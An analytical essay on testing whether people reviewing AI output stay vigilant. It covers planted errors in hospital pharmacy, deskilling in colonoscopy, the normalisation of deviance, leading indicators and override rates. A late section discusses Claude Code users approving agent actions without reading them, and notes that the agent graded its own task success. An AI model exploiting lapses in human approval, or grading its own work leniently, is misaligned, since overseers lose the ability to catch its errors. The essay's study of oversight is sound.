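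Reviewing ten planted errors a week takes about 12 minutes, at 72 seconds each. Even pharmacists with no spare time can manage that, although it leaves them less time for real orders. The hospital could plant 50 a week and reach 200 in a month, but reviewing them would take an hour a week, and there would be 25 planted errors for every real one.

Scores for individual pharmacists are much less reliable. If the two share ten planted errors a week equally, each gets 20 in four weeks. A pharmacist whose true catch rate stayed at 90% would still score 80% or lower in about 13% of those periods. If the hospital copied the airports and sent her for retraining each time, she would go once or twice a year even though her catch rate had not changed. Results for each error type would also be unreliable, since each of the four types would get only two or three tests a week. Hospitals that shared a set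 of planted errors could pool their results by type, but the pooled figure would not show which hospital had the problem.

The mix of errors must also stay the same from one period to the next. Suppose pharmacists catch all of the blatant errors and 80% of the subtle ones. If half of the planted errors are blatant and half are subtle, their overall catch rate is 90%. If the hospital later plants only subtle errors, the rate falls to 80% even though the pharmacists are just as careful as before. The team should record how often people miss each planted error, as the airports do, and retire any that pharmacists have come to recognise.

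### Why planting errors can make people more careful

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did (described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Later studies found the same effect with baggage images, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one.

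People seem to miss rare targets partly because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for common and rare targets, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

These experiments mostly tested visual search, and checking a medication order also requires reading and judgement, so the size of the effect may differ. But the conditions are similar. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that real targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks, and the medication team's rate is 0.2%. By contrast, in each of the two trials with human reviewers, more than a fifth of the AI outputs were wrong. Reviewers who see so many errors may be more alert than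 usual, so even the poor catch rates in those trials could be higher than reviewers would achieve at work.

The same effect complicates any programme of planted errors. If 1,000 drafts contain two real dangerous errors, planting ten more raises the rate from 0.2% to about 1.2%. The pharmacists might then read more carefully because they are finding errors more often.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues demonstrated this in the laboratory in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among L shapes, and only a tenth of the real displays contained one. The students found more of the Ts in the real displays when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and revealed its position after each answer. A further experiment suggested that this feedback was not essential, and that people seemed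 to search better because they now thought the target was more common. The hospital therefore could not avoid the effect by keeping test results secret, since a pharmacist who catches an overdose already knows that overdoses happen.

The benefit was also narrow. When students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved mainly on the letter that was planted more often. If the hospital planted only overdoses, its pharmacists might get better at finding overdoses but not at noticing orders under the wrong patient's name. The measured catch rate would then be too high, both because the test had made the pharmacists more alert and because it covered only the errors they had practised finding.

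If the hospital plants errors permanently and at a steady rate, the extra alertness is welcome, and a fall in the catch rate still means something has changed. The catch rate becomes misleading if the hospital plants errors for one month a year and assumes the result holds for the other eleven. Stopping after a run of good scores would also be risky, because the planted errors may have contributed to those scores.

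A group of hospitals could measure how planted errors affect review by planting five a week at some sites and 20 at others, then having outside pharmacists re-read a large sample of real orders from both. If the sites with more planted errors also caught more of the real ones, the test would be improving review as well as measuring it. One hospital with two pharmacists could not collect enough data for this comparison.

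### Testing people with the AI switched off

Besides planting errors to test how well people check an AI's work, the hospital can switch the AI off to test how well they do the work themselves. They need that skill in case the system fails, and also for ordinary review, because a pharmacist who can no longer work out a dose will struggle to recognise a wrong one.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their standard performance measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so this measure has good predictive validity, which a planted-error score does not.

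Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while doctors got used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

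Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After they started using it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The later group also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it.

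Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, told the Science Media Centre that the study provided the first real-world data that might indicate deskilling from AI in diagnostic colonoscopy. Other experts were more doubtful about the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier. Another comment there described major changes to the endoscopy department midway through the study.

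Those numbers are weaker evidence for the workload explanation than they appear. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and these increased mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list. Total workload may therefore have grown much less. But the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the adjustments missed, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

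The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than they found without it in the same months but less than they had found unaided before it arrived. Since randomised trials usually show that AI raises detection, something else may have lowered detection in all examinations after the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that AI looks helpful in trials partly because exposure to it has made doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. Their data cannot show which explanation is right, and they call for randomised crossover trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

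A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before the AI period and 30.0% after it. For the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about three.

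Both results can be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time of the final test, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish study is more relevant to the medication team, whose pharmacists would also alternate between working with and without AI.

The hospital can avoid some of the problems in these studies by testing pharmacists on prepared cases, so that a change in the patients can't affect the scores. Each pharmacist would work out orders from the records alone before the AI goes live, then repeat the exercise every few months with new cases of equal difficulty, so that nobody can improve by remembering the answers. The hospital should schedule the tests at similar levels of workload and decide in advance what to do if a score falls. Yuichi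 Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. More practice without the AI is an obvious thing to try, but the hospital would have to test whether it works.

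## The sceptical view and the record of leading indicators

Every measure discussed so far gives a hospital a number that could get worse before a patient dies. Sceptics doubt that people inside the hospital would recognise the change as a warning. They argue that each step of drift looks normal to the people taking it, and that investigators can identify the warning signs only because they know which accident followed. Studies comparing leading indicators with later harm have not resolved the question, and most are weak.

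### How danger comes to look normal

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the sociologist Barry Turner compared public inquiries into three disasters. He found that the organisations held rigid beliefs and disregarded complaints from outsiders. He also found what he called decoys, problems that absorb attention while a more dangerous one develops, so that an organisation can miss a warning even while working hard on safety.

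The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something similar at NASA, which lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Both accidents began with a kind of damage that engineers had seen for years. On Challenger it was erosion of the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, and on Columbia it was foam that broke off and struck the shuttle. *System Effects* explains why neither looked like an emergency. Signals were often mixed, because a flight with little or no damage would follow a bad one and convince engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some were weak, because the worst damage happened in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Others became routine, and recurring damage began to seem like evidence that the shuttle was performing as predicted.

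Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers added heat-resistant putty to protect the O-rings, and the shuttle kept returning safely. Some of them warned about cold weather before Challenger's last flight but did not have enough data to persuade the managers. This habit of mind persisted even after Columbia broke up. A few days later, the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam about as big as the piece that had hit the shuttle, discounted foam as the probable cause and said, "We were comfortable with it."

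The same thing could happen to the medication team. The first time a nurse stopped a tenfold overdose at the bedside, the pharmacists would probably want to know how they had missed it. By the tenth time, they might see each catch as proof that the nurses' check works.

In *Why we need new accident models*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker takes the argument further with the case of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail failed. The mechanism needed regular greasing to stop its thread from wearing away. Over three decades, the airline industry's maintenance committees and the airline lengthened the interval between greasings.

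| Year | What changed | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Manufacturer's original recommendation | 300 to 350 |
| 1985 | Greasing moved to every second routine check | 700 |
| 1987 | Routine checks became less frequent | 1,000 |
| 1991 | Routine checks became less frequent | 1,200 |
| 1994 | Routine checks became less frequent | 1,600 |
| 1996 | Greasing every eight months, with no limit on hours | About 2,550 |

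The interval grew roughly eightfold, but no decision after 1985 lengthened it by more than about 60%. Each change saved money and followed years of safe flying at the previous interval. The interval between wear checks also grew, from 2,500 flight hours to about 9,550. At the last check, in 1997, the wear was exactly at the permitted limit. A repeat measurement showed less wear, so the airline returned the plane to service without replacing the parts. Nobody had to record the wear measurements, so there was no way to notice a trend.

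Dekker concludes that in very safe industries, accidents come from normal work and do not follow a run of incidents. The mechanics greased the screw at night from a lift, sometimes in the rain, reaching through panels with barely enough room for one hand. They did not report this as a problem because the job was always like that. If Dekker is right, counting failures of controls in use, as Hopkins advises, will miss whatever people no longer see as failures. A late wear check might have counted as an incident in 1984, but by 1996 the official schedule allowed the same delay.

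Dekker's example leaves more room for warning than his conclusion suggests. Anyone who compared the greasing interval with the original recommendation would have seen how far it had moved. Slow changes in review time need a fixed baseline for the same reason. But airlines extend the maintenance intervals of many parts, and most of those extensions do not end in a crash. Dekker does not say how many other intervals grew eightfold without harm, so his case cannot show whether such a comparison would have been a useful alarm or would have flagged hundreds of harmless extensions as well.

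### Choosing the signals afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once something has happened, that people should have seen it coming. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) uses it to explain why spotting the precursors of accidents seems so much easier than it is. Leveson thinks major accidents always have warning signs, but even she accepts that people often see them as noise beforehand and may be able to interpret them only in hindsight.

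After the Challenger accident, according to Vaughan, NASA set up systems to record every anomaly and analyse trends. Just before the loss of Columbia, the shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month. Leveson reports that none of them helped predict the accident or identify the programme's drift towards higher risk.

A large set of metrics can worsen hindsight bias. Suppose each of the 600 metrics had a 1% chance of looking alarming in an ordinary month. Managers would then see about six alarms a month, or 72 a year, even if nothing were wrong, and would have to take them all equally seriously. An investigator who already knew that foam had destroyed the shuttle could find one or two alarms connected with foam among the 72 and conclude that managers had ignored a warning.

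Leveson's explanation is that NASA gathered data in the hope that some of it would prove useful, when it should have worked out what to measure from the assumptions that safety depended on. That may well be right, but a sceptic can reply that it is easy to call the metrics badly chosen once the shuttle has been lost. A fair test requires people to name their indicators and alarm thresholds in advance, then count every alarm, including those at organisations that never had an accident.

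Vaughan found that everyone at NASA already knew about the foam and O-ring problems and that the dispute was over how much damage was acceptable, so more data on foam would not have been enough. People responsible for oversight relied on the engineers' own assessments, and NASA's internal safety staff could not run independent tests. Vaughan does not think the accidents were inevitable. She points out that people have more time to intervene when safety erodes slowly, and that NASA did stop flights for problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. A chart of the medication team's review times will likewise achieve little unless someone outside the team can question what the pharmacists and their manager have come to accept.

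### Why most alarms will be false

If accidents were rare, most alarms would be false even if the hospital had chosen a good indicator in advance.

Many dangerous orders that reach a patient do no lasting harm. Suppose that at a single hospital, a death from an AI-drafted order follows only one quarter in 200, or once in 50 years. Suppose also that an indicator raises an alarm in 80% of the quarters that precede a death and in 10% of other quarters. The table shows what 50 hospitals could expect over ten years.

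| | Death follows | No death follows | Total quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 199 | 207 |
| No alarm | 2 | 1,791 | 1,793 |
| Total | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |

Of the 207 alarms, 8 (about 4%) precede a death. For half the alarms to precede a death, the indicator would have to flag only one ordinary quarter in 250 instead of one in ten. A measure of human attention is unlikely to be that accurate, because a busy winter or a new pharmacist can also change how long reviews take.

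An indicator with a 4% hit rate may still be useful. A death is about 35 times as likely after a quarter with an alarm as after one without. If following up every alarm prevented half of the deaths that would otherwise have followed, the hospitals would carry out about 52 investigations for each life saved. That is worthwhile if an investigation means a few days of extra re-reads, but probably not if it means switching off the AI for months. Each hospital would get an alarm about once every two and a half years, which is manageable. But if a hospital used ten such indicators and their false alarms were independent, at least one would go off in about 65% of ordinary quarters, and managers would soon learn to ignore them.

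Requiring two indicators to agree would reduce false alarms. If each had the same accuracy and their errors were unrelated, about 24% of joint alarms would precede a death, although the hospitals would miss nearly four in ten deaths instead of two in ten. But the errors would probably be related, since a flu outbreak could shorten reviews and delay re-reads in the same week. The National Academy of Engineering describes the same trade-off in incident reporting, where a high threshold misses unexpected dangers and a low one can overwhelm the system with false alarms.

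The indicator is also hard to test because deaths are rare. Fifty hospitals would need ten years to record ten deaths, and eight correct warnings out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of about 49% to 94%. By then the hospitals would have replaced their AI several times, so the result would describe a system no longer in use.

### What the studies found

Researchers have mostly tested leading indicators on more common kinds of harm. In *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes*, Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 48 studies published since 2010 that compared leading indicators with workplace injuries, accidents or other lagging indicators. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, commissioned the review. All but one of the studies reported some benefit, but many lacked suitable statistical tests to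 support it. The reviewers accepted that 27 studies had found a favourable association, judged the effect unclear in 20, and found no effect in one.

| What the study evaluated | Studies | Results |
|---|---|---|
| A new guideline, tool or process | 15 | All reported an association, but only three reported its statistical significance |
| Safety climate or culture | 5 | All reported a favourable association, four with statistical significance |
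| Audits and inspections | 2 | One concluded that there was no relationship |
| Monitoring of safety | 1 | Statistically significant relationship |
| Several kinds of indicator | 25 | Sixteen reported statistically significant relationships |

The top row is the least relevant to prediction. If injuries fall after a company introduces a new safety tool, the tool may have worked, but that doesn't show that any measure gave advance warning. The results for safety climate, meaning how employees perceive their organisation's commitment to safety, are closer to the evidence an early warning would need, though there are only five studies.

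Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues rated seven of the 48 studies as being at low risk of bias, 27 as moderate, 14 as high and none as very low. All were observational, so an apparent effect could have come from some other difference between companies or periods. Most reported several analyses, and no study found an effect in all of them. Some of the effects they did find could be due to chance, because a researcher who tests ten useless indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that seems to work.

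The review may also have missed good evidence. Its search required a reference to the concept of leading indicators, so it would have missed a study that only compared inspections with injuries, for example. The reviewers could not obtain 50 of the 266 papers they wanted to read in full. Their findings are a reason to distrust confident claims for leading indicators, but they do not show that the indicators fail.

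The question is hard to answer with data from a single company. In *Utilizing construction safety leading and lagging indicators to measure project safety performance*, Versteeg, Bigelow and colleagues (2019) tested whether, across 47 projects by one Canadian contractor, those with more site inspections or more toolbox talks (short safety briefings for workers) had fewer injuries. The relationships went in the expected direction but were very small, and only those with injuries needing first aid were statistically significant. There were too few serious injuries for a proper test. Versteeg and colleagues concluded that most single employers will have the same problem, and that studies need to combine data from many companies.

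They also summarise two earlier studies, each of a single project. Rajendran (2013) followed a construction project for 37 weeks. Weeks with better scores for planning and safe behaviour tended to have fewer incidents and first-aid injuries, with correlations between about −0.5 and −0.64. These fairly strong correlations would account for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the variation from week to week. Site audit scores, one of the most common choices of leading indicator, had almost no relationship with injuries.

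In the other study, Lingard and colleagues (2017) followed 11 indicators over a five-year construction project in Australia and examined which changes came first. More toolbox talks (safety briefings) led to fewer injuries over the first four months. For the next two months, injuries led to more toolbox talks, evidently because managers were reacting to accidents.

That kind of reaction can hide a measure's usefulness or make a good practice look harmful. If a hospital doubles its re-reads of medication orders after every serious error, its records will show the most re-reads around the worst periods. Someone who compared re-reads with errors without checking which came first might conclude that re-reading is pointless. The medication team should therefore record why it changed a safety activity as well as when.

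Most of this research concerns everyday injuries. Of the 48 studies in the Lloyd's Register Foundation review, 18 were about construction, and injuries were the most common outcome. As Hopkins argued about BP, such injuries are mostly unrelated to the risk of an explosion, so good evidence on toolbox talks would not show that anyone can foresee a disaster. Research on major hazards could instead study a more frequent event that is a step towards the disaster, such as a leak, although people can measure a leak every day and still not see the disaster coming.

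### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the head of its reactor vessel, a steel cap six inches thick that helps keep radioactive cooling water inside. Acid had eaten through the steel, leaving only a lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was bulging slightly and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later estimated, with great uncertainty, that the vessel head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

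GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, examines how the NRC missed the problem. In April 2000, the NRC had introduced a rating system that combined inspection results with indicators that the plants reported, including equipment failures and leaks of cooling water. Green meant acceptable performance, while white, yellow and red meant increasingly serious problems. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until the operator found the hole.

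The corrosion had probably been under way for at least four years. Cooling water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, was leaking through cracks in tubes that pass through the vessel head. The plant had many signs that something was wrong.

| Sign | Earlier level | Level while the head corroded | How people interpreted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained loss of cooling water | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute after a repair in 1999 | Well below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute |
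| Boric acid in the air coolers | Coolers seldom needed cleaning | 28 cleanings between late 1998 and May 2001 | The operator made cleaning a routine job |
| Boric acid and rust in radiation monitor filters | New filters about once a month | Monitors clogged and stopped working hundreds of times | NRC inspectors called the rust a "distraction to plant personnel" |
| Deposits on the vessel head | Not reported | Rust-coloured acid in photographs from 2000 | An inspector assumed the operator would clean it off |

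The plant also had a decoy of the kind Turner described. In 1998, a faulty relief valve helped push the unexplained leakage as high as 0.8 gallons a minute. The operator repaired the valve the following year, and the NRC concluded that the repair had worked, although the leakage remained at least two and a half times its earlier level.

The rating system made the leak less visible. From 2000, inspectors could report only problems that the NRC considered more than minor. Since the leakage was below the limit, they stopped reporting it. The NRC also had a good opinion of the operator, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

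Supporters of leading indicators can point out that the warnings were physical and measurable, and came years early. The NRC had compared the leakage with a fixed limit from 1973 and should have paid more attention to the change from the plant's own normal level. According to GAO, the tube beside the hole leaked only about 0.025 gallons a minute, so a plant could suffer severe corrosion while staying far below the limit. A rule requiring an explanation whenever leakage doubled or monthly maintenance became weekly would have raised the alarm.

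Sceptics can cite the same facts. Inspectors knew about the clogged filters and the leakage, but not that these could mean the vessel head was corroding. The tube beside the hole accounted for at most about a sixth of the unexplained leakage, and daily leakage measurements varied so much that they could be negative. GAO compiled its list of signs after the hole was found, when it knew what to look for. It does not report how many other plants had similar leaks and clogged filters but a sound vessel head, so nobody can calculate from this case how often the proposed rule would have raised a false alarm.

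The warning that led to the discovery came from the Oconee plant in South Carolina, where inspections in spring 2001 found large cracks in the same type of tube. The industry then identified the other reactors that had run long enough, and at high enough temperatures, to be at similar risk. Davis-Besse was among them, and the NRC asked for an inspection by the end of the year. This looks more like checking an assumption than watching a trend, and it worked even though Davis-Besse's ratings were still green.

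The response at Davis-Besse nearly came too late. The operator wanted to put off shutting down for an inspection until a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and one of the operator's own managers agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. But the NRC believed it needed more direct proof to order a shutdown, and nobody could get that proof while the reactor was running. The two sides compromised on mid-February. A hospital could face the same problem if it refused to pause its AI until someone proved that pharmacists were missing dangerous errors. It would be better to agree beforehand how much evidence justifies a closer look, and to require far less than it would take to blame anybody.

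GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to detect early signs of deteriorating safety, including changes in an operator's approach to safety. The NRC refused, saying this would involve it in managing the plants. GAO replied that it was asking the NRC to analyse data, not to manage plants.

### Finding weak controls without forecasting accidents

The best reply to the sceptics is that an indicator can be useful without predicting accidents. If a hospital plants errors to test its pharmacists and they catch only half of the tenfold overdoses, it has found a serious weakness whether or not anyone dies that year.

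On this view, many of the 199 false alarms in the earlier table may not have been false. A patient dies only if a draft order is dangerous, the pharmacist and the nurse both miss it, and the dose can kill that patient. Protection can be dangerously weak for months without all of these happening together. Even after the fourfold rise in risk in the original example, most quarters would pass without a dangerous order reaching a patient, so a perfect measure of the catch rate would look like a poor predictor.

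The National Academy of Engineering lists several uses for precursors that don't depend on forecasting. They can reveal new ways for a system to fail, show whether a safety measure has worked, and keep people alert where accidents are rare. They can also show that two supposedly independent controls tend to fail together. Suppose pharmacists skim 10% of orders and nurses skip 10% of bedside checks. If these lapses were unrelated, about 1% of orders would get neither check. But if both happen mainly on understaffed nights, the figure might be 5%. The hospital can find this out by matching its records, without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

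Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues reach a similar position after finding little comparable evidence. They suggest that leading indicators may currently be most useful when an organisation tailors them to its own setting and uses them to confirm that its most important controls are working.

A manager who accepts this reply can no longer present a row of good results as evidence that no accident is coming, or say how many deaths a better score would prevent. The case for each indicator then depends on two claims, that the control matters and that the indicator measures it, and either could be wrong. At Davis-Besse, the leakage figure measured something important, but people judged it against the wrong limit. The reply also does not address dangers that nobody has thought to control. And it weakens the case for calling the indicators "leading", since a measure that reliably finds weak controls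 may not change in time to prevent an accident.

It does make testing much easier. The hospitals would no longer need ten years of data on deaths to find out whether short reviews are a bad sign. They could check whether pharmacists miss more planted errors when their reviews get shorter. If 50 hospitals each planted ten errors a week, they would have 500 results within a week. They could then compare both measures with the number of errors that nurses stop at the bedside. At the rates in the running example, 50 hospitals would see about 230 such errors a year, compared with one death.

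None of the studies covered so far tested whether a measure of how people review AI outputs predicts later accidents. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest, but they compared review time with the defects people missed in the same short laboratory task. Neither *Habituation at the Gate* nor Agarwal and colleagues tracked later bugs.

Software projects would be a good place to start, because their public records show who reviewed a change and whether someone later had to fix or remove it. Researchers could choose their measures and thresholds in advance, then test whether code approved quickly or without comment caused more problems over the following months. They would have to account for developers reviewing the riskiest changes most carefully. Otherwise, careful review could appear to cause bugs, just as toolbox talks could appear to cause injuries.

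## Whether fewer overrides mean better AI or weaker review

Until somebody does that research, organisations have to interpret the measures they already collect. The override rate is one of the easiest to get, but it can fall either because the AI has improved or because reviewers have stopped noticing its mistakes.

A little algebra shows why the two look alike. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the reviewers' catch rate, and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers override by mistake. Then:

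override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

share of outputs with an uncaught error = *e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose the medication team counts every mistake worth correcting, such as a badly timed dose, and 10% of drafts contain one. The pharmacists catch 80% of these mistakes and needlessly change 2% of the correct drafts. The table shows what happens to 1,000 drafts if the AI's error rate halves, if the catch rate halves, and if both do.

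| | Starting point | AI's error rate halves | Catch rate halves | Both halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong drafts that pharmacists catch | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Correct drafts that pharmacists override | 18 | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| Override rate | 9.8% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Uncaught errors | 20 (2%) | 10 (1%) | 60 (6%) | 30 (3%) |

The override rate is 5.9% with a better AI and 5.8% with weaker review. Ordinary weekly variation would hide that difference, yet pharmacists miss six times as many errors with weaker review as with a better AI.

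The last column may be the most realistic, since people have good reason to relax when an AI improves. The drafts contain half as many errors as before, but more errors get past review. In this example, the catch rate could fall from 80% to 60% before the hospital lost the whole benefit of the better AI.

The override rate is even less useful when errors are rare. If the team counts only dangerous errors, which affect two drafts in 1,000, and still changes 2% of the safe drafts, about nine in ten overrides are changes to safe drafts. Even a steep fall in the catch rate would then barely change the override rate. As an AI gets more accurate, a growing share of overrides are changes to work that was already right.

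### Fewer overrides of an unchanged AI

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides real data for the algebra. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was wrong about exactly 25% of the cars. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with an explanation for each.

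| Share of all decisions, except where stated | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 35.1% | 25.9% |
| Overrides of correct advice | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Uncaught errors | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Catch rate (share of wrong advice) | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Overrides fell by about a quarter although the AI was no better. More errors got through, but people also rejected good advice less often, so their decisions improved on average. Wrongful overrides fell by 7.2 percentage points and uncaught errors rose by 2.0, so the fuller display did more harm than good if an uncaught error is more than 3.6 times as harmful as a wrongful override. That may not be true for a used car, but it clearly is for a medication order, where an uncaught error can mean an overdose and a wrongful override means a few minutes of redrafting.

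The fall in the catch rate is less certain than the fall in overrides. Mishra and colleagues tested four versions of the display, and the differences in catch rate among them could have been due to chance. When they pooled the groups, people who saw the separate verdicts caught significantly fewer errors (35.8% against 41.9%). The participants were also amateurs who would have done better by accepting everything, since the AI was right 75% of the time. Pharmacists ought to add more by reviewing the AI's work.

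Even when the AI's accuracy is known, the same override rate can lead to very different outcomes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. These people are always right if they override only its wrong answers, but right only a third of the time if they override only its correct ones.

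### Claude Code's experienced users

The same ambiguity affects the best-known figures on how people supervise AI agents. At the time of the study, Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software, by default asked the user to approve each action. Users could instead let it act without asking, and could interrupt it while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Among the company's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate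 on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check every step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, the staff figures reflect a better agent that needs less help.

Experienced users may instead have stopped checking most actions, and the extra interruptions may not make up for it. Someone who has turned off approval requests can't reject an action before it happens, so she has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if she intervened less overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

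The comparison between new and experienced users also has problems. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised the AI differently from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer new users towards approving each action.

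The staff figures look more convincing because they include a measure of success. But Claude itself judged whether each task succeeded, and a model that overlooks a mistake while doing a task may overlook it again when grading the result. If the success figures are right, the agent's error rate fell, which would explain at least some of the drop in interventions. Even then, people may also have become less watchful, as in the last column of the worked example.

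The evidence about the approval requests themselves is stronger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users accept 93% of them and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high acceptance rate could be sensible. Anthropic still suspects that many users click without reading, partly because users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. That comparison is suggestive at best, since people may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

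Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval request in each person's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A better AI cannot explain that decline, because the researchers chose the dangerous commands. The decline could partly reflect differences between people, since each tester faced only one such command. The testers were also not risking their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison, who writes independently about AI software, accepted that asking people to approve every few steps does not keep them safe, but pointed out that the automated check still let 11% through.

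So the favourable reading is hard to sustain for individual approvals. It may still hold for people who let the agent run and watch what it does, because the experiment did not test them. Testing this would require measuring how many of the agent's serious mistakes those users interrupt. The rejection rate will be even harder to interpret from now on, because the automated check became the default on most individual and team plans in August. Users now see fewer requests, so any difference from earlier figures may reflect the product change as well as a change in user behaviour.

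### When overriding is usually right

A very high override rate does not necessarily mean that people are reviewing badly. For example, prescribing software raises an alert when a doctor's order looks unsafe, and the doctor can either change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. If nine in ten alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who judges every alert correctly will override 90% of them, and a doctor who dismisses alerts without reading them may have a similar rate.

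With AI drafts, harm comes from accepting wrong outputs, which happens at a rate of *e* × (1 − *d*), whereas with alerts it comes from overriding correct ones, which happens at a rate of (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Researchers have tried to separate good overrides from bad ones by having pharmacists or doctors read the patients' records. These pharmacists or doctors typically compared the prescriber's stated reason with published guidelines and criteria agreed beforehand. The table gives results from one of the reviewed studies, by Nanji and colleagues, which covered outpatient care from 2009 to 2011.

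| Type of alert | Alerts that prescribers overrode | Overrides that the researchers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

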